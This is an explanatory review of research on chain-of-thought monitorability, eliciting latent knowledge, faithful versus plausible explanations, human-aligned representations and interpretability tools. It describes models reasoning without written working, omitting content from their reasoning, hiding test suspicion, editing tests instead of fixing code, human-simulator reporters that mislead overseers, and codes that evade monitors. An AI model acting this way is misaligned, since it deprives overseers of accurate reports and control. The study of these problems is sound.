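One of these properties is the need to write things down. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, its text has to contain at least some of the information that the answer depends on. The institute therefore measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a problem without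 working doesn't show that a model's written reasoning is false. But the model then depends less on the text, so its chain of thought doesn't need to be as faithful.

The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often they omit things in ordinary use.

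OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated where these two abilities come from. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p(next word))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The basic aim of early training on large amounts of text is to lower perplexity, so progress in that training also reduces the need for written reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also reduced that need. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over what the reasoning contains.

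OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement, in March 2026, that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor, because that statement described the models of the time. The expected decline in monitorability comes partly from making models better at predicting text, so it would probably continue even if developers stopped rewarding convincing reasoning.

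## Is human-plausible reasoning a sound target for alignment?

Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers leave it alone, so they have to decide what to aim for instead. They could aim for reasoning that people find plausible. Alignment, in the wider sense used here, means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Plausible reasoning helps with that only if models act on the reasons they appear to use and those reasons are good.

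### Arguments for plausible reasoning

Fel and colleagues expect human-like models to be more predictable because people can prepare for mistakes that they might make themselves. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, make a similar argument about how people and models represent the world. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would probably draw the wrong lesson.

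The argument holds only if the model shares people's reasons as well as their attention maps. A classifier that attends to "superb" but decides by genre will misclassify a review that calls a horror film superb, and no one could predict that error from its attention map. Human errors are not always foreseeable either. Few people would have predicted that 20 of 24 radiologists would fail to report a gorilla inserted into a lung CT scan.

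**Oversight.** People can only check reasons they can follow. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the practical reason that AI agents may work in critical infrastructure or on AI safety research, where people need to detect mistakes and intervene. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes AI reasoning in human language as an opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave, but one that developers could easily lose.

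This is a good argument for reasoning that people can understand, but not for reasoning that they find convincing. A supervisor learns a lot from a chain of thought that contains a plan to edit the tests instead of fixing the program, but rewarding plausibility would discourage the model from writing that plan down. People can also understand reasons they wouldn't have thought of, like the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

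Several models often fit the same training data equally well. For example, when the X-rays that showed COVID-19 were also the ones that came from papers or websites, a model could fit the data by detecting either the disease or the source. Ilyas and colleagues propose using a human prior to choose between such models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that where people represent the world accurately, their representations can help a model learn from fewer examples.

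This argument is hard to reject, but it shows only that training needs some prior, not that the prior should be human attention. Testing on X-rays from a second hospital would have exposed the COVID-19 shortcut without anyone recording a radiologist's gaze.

### The human simulator

Rewarding a model for human reasons may also teach it to predict what people would accept instead of reasoning as they do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but does not report.

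In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally.

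The researchers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator turns the predictor's information into an answer, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

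| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The camera shows a theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A fake picture hides a theft | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Only cases like the first two can provide reliable training labels, and the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on those cases. Human mistakes make training favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels and the human simulator with none.

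Training on human rationales could similarly produce a model that relies on the words people highlight, or one that predicts which words they would highlight but bases its decision on something else. Researchers can test a film-review classifier for this by changing a word and seeing whether its classification changes, but testing a reporter on thefts that nobody can detect is much harder.

Some proposed solutions penalise reporters that are easy to convert into predictors of human answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a human simulator could be scrambled so that nothing else can use it. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, so preferring simpler reporters would not help. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center could describe a case in which each training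 strategy it had thought of would fail.

These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and consider it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments on attention maps, top-layer training changed little beyond the map it rewarded, while strict rollout training changed what the model relied on.

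### Who benefits from a convincing explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things for several purposes, such as learning, teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. Plausibility serves persuasion, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is true. Someone who asks an AI system for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Rewarding plausibility therefore gives the system a goal that conflicts with its user's. When the decision is wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg liken an explanation meant to inform to an innocent mistake, and one meant to persuade to a lie.

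They illustrate the danger with an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. People tend to avoid giving such a reason because it looks prejudiced, so a model trained to imitate their highlights would highlight "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a reader who saw that highlight would think the model had merely misunderstood the word.

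The objection is persuasive when training shapes only the explanation. It is weaker when training changes the decision, because a model that stopped using "Iran" could give a more plausible and more accurate explanation. Calling the explanation a lie suggests an intention that a small classifier probably does not have. The responsibility seems to belong to the developers who chose the reward.

### When human reasons are not good enough

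The Iran example also shows that human rationales can be biased, because they contain only the reasons people are willing to give. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained on human data may reproduce or amplify social biases, and that an average over many people may not represent any of them. These problems also affect labels, so they are not specific to human-attention supervision. But a human rationale, unlike a label alone, can make a biased decision look respectable.

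Human reasons may also be too limited. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as tasks where human representations may not help, and suggest that models should instead match the physical or mathematical laws involved. How much ability a model loses by being limited to human reasons depends on how strictly training enforces the limit. Requiring human reasons also has little benefit when people can check the result itself, as with a chess move. The conflict between ability and human-plausible reasoning is more serious when a model's answer is probably better than a person's but nobody can check it.

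### Training for faithfulness

An alternative is to reward explanations for being accurate instead of convincing. One approach builds this into the model's design, with a selector that chooses some words from a text and a predictor that answers from those words alone. Researchers often call the chosen words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how such an explanation can still mislead. The selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the highlights for the predictor, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. They call this a Trojan explanation. To look for such codes in three existing systems, they trained a new classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles in four classes, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 35 to 42%. On long film reviews, where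 guessing gives 50%, it scored 54% for one system and 69% for another.

The positions therefore contained information about the answer, but the predictors may not have used it. The positions may have differed only because sports and business articles have their most useful words in different places. The Iran example shows another way to defeat the design, in which the selector reaches its answer from "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", a word selected to lead the predictor to the same answer.

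These designs can also reduce accuracy. Their error rates were between 0% and 199% higher than those of a similar model that read the whole text, depending on the system and dataset.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first makes its prediction from the full text and the selector then chooses supporting words. A final check confirms that the predictor gives the same prediction from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the prediction, and accuracy does not drop. But the method guarantees only that the words support the prediction, not that they include everything that mattered. If "disappointed" alone produced a negative prediction, it would pass the check and "Iran" would still be left out.

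Training on deletion tests has a related weakness, since a model can learn to behave well only when it sees the filler that replaces deleted parts of the input. Faithfulness is a better target than plausibility, but researchers can reward only a measure of it, and a model can score well on that measure without being faithful.

### Matching human similarity judgements

A model could learn which things people consider alike instead of copying where they look. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. An ordinary vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images shared a texture, colour or background, whereas people would group lizards with other animals.

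The researchers first adjusted a strong image network, the teacher, to predict people's choices and how uncertain they were. The teacher then judged about 10 million sets of three ImageNet photos, far more than people could have judged. Finally, other networks learned to match the teacher's probabilities for which two images belonged together:

loss = Σ p(teacher) ln( p(teacher) / p(network) ) + λ × (change in the network's parameters)²

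In an invented example, the three images are a lizard, a dog and a fern:

| Most similar pair | Teacher | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first part of the loss is 0.86, and training lowers it by bringing the network's representations of the lizard and the dog closer together. The second part helps preserve what the network has already learned.

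As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the same networks with a teacher that had not learned from human judgements. The next table shows how often each network chose the same odd one out as most people when the images came from three different categories. Guessing would give 33.3%, and individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time.

| Network | Before training | Ordinary teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
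|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP (trained on images and text) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the ImageNet classifier's gain came from copying a strong teacher model, whether or not that teacher had learned from human judgements. But the human judgements added 12 to 19 points across the three networks, and DINOv2 improved only with them.

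The networks also became uncertain about more of the same cases as people. In these broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This is some of the best evidence for the argument about foreseeable errors, because a supervisor could guess which cases would be difficult for a network.

Training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which networks had only one labelled example of each class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photos that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 points. Both comparisons are with the original networks, so some of the gain may again come from copying a stronger teacher.

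Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that partial agreement with people might be worse than little agreement. They treat learning as communication through questions of the form "is A more like B than C?". If the learner's representation gives a different answer from the person's with probability ε, each answer conveys at most this much information:

information = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With no disagreement, each answer conveys one bit. When ε is 0.1, each answer conveys 0.53 bits, so the learner needs almost twice as many answers. When ε is 0.4, it needs about 34 times as many. The answers are useless at 0.5 but become useful again above that, because a learner who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them.

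This predicts a U-shaped relationship between a network's agreement with people and its accuracy, which appeared in a comparison of 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The table gives the average accuracy of the five networks that agreed with people most, the five closest to average agreement and the five that agreed least.

| Test images | Most agreement | Average | Least |
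|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The theory may not explain why the least human-like networks did fairly well. Its worst case is a network whose representations have nothing to do with people's, which would disagree with them on about half the questions. The least human-like networks may have had better designs or training. Across all 491 networks, the correlations between accuracy on these images and distance from average agreement were only 0.11 to 0.24. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good performance but not necessary. Comparing existing networks cannot establish even that agreement is often sufficient, though Muttenthaler and colleagues' training results support it.

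Similarity judgements could miss what matters for a particular decision. A network could learn that polar bears resemble other bears and still rely on snow to identify one. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures, and that their method ignores context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this last limitation.

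A network could also meet this target without basing its answers on the similarities it was trained to match. The loss covers the similarities between its representations, but a later layer could still base its answer on a small part of the representation that hardly affects them. The teacher is also a kind of human simulator, since it learned to predict people's choices. That is less worrying here than in the vault example, because the aim is to learn how people group things, not to discover a hidden fact.

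### Resisting small changes

Adversarial training is another way to build in a human prior. It uses no human attention maps, but it tends to make a model's gradient maps look more meaningful to people.

For example, suppose two classes have averages of +1 and −1 on a visible feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages of +0.1 and −0.1 on a faint feature, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the visible feature and 40 for the faint one. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the faint feature, although the classes differ ten times as much on the visible one.

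If an attacker can move each feature by 0.2, the faint feature can no longer separate the classes. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0, and the gradient points along the difference that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version of this task and find that adversarial training produces a classifier that reflects both the shape of the data and the changes an attacker can make.

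Adversarial training misses shortcuts that are large enough to see. No tiny change to an image turns snow into grass, so an adversarially trained network could still rely on snow to recognise polar bears. The training also discards some useful features, which costs the network some accuracy.

Adversarial training is harder to game than a loss on saliency maps, because it rewards correct answers rather than human-looking gradients. A network might still resist only the kind of attack used in training, so researchers need to test it against others.

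### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its internal activity, without asking it to explain itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

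One of the available tools translates activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns a list of internal values, h, into a written description, and the other tries to recover the values from the description alone:

loss = ‖h − values recovered from the description‖²

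A description that leaves out important information makes the values harder to recover. After training, the recovered values accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

To test whether the descriptions reflected what the model used, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet. The description of its internal values suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into internal values, and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and the new lines most often ended in "mouse" or "house".

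The tool has also helped researchers find real problems. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with answers in other languages. The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can check this directly, but such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

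However, the descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that tools for translating activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team has also given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but that "failure to do so tells us little".

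These descriptions could also mislead for the same reason Trojan explanations can. The loss rewards only accurate recovery, so the two language models could in principle use a code that means something different to a human reader. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised them for drifting too far from that starting point. This makes the descriptions sound natural but does not make them true, so even this method relies partly on plausibility.

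The risk would be greater if developers used such a tool for training as well as monitoring. Rewarding a model whenever the tool's description of its activity looked harmless could teach it to represent harmful plans in ways the tool misses.
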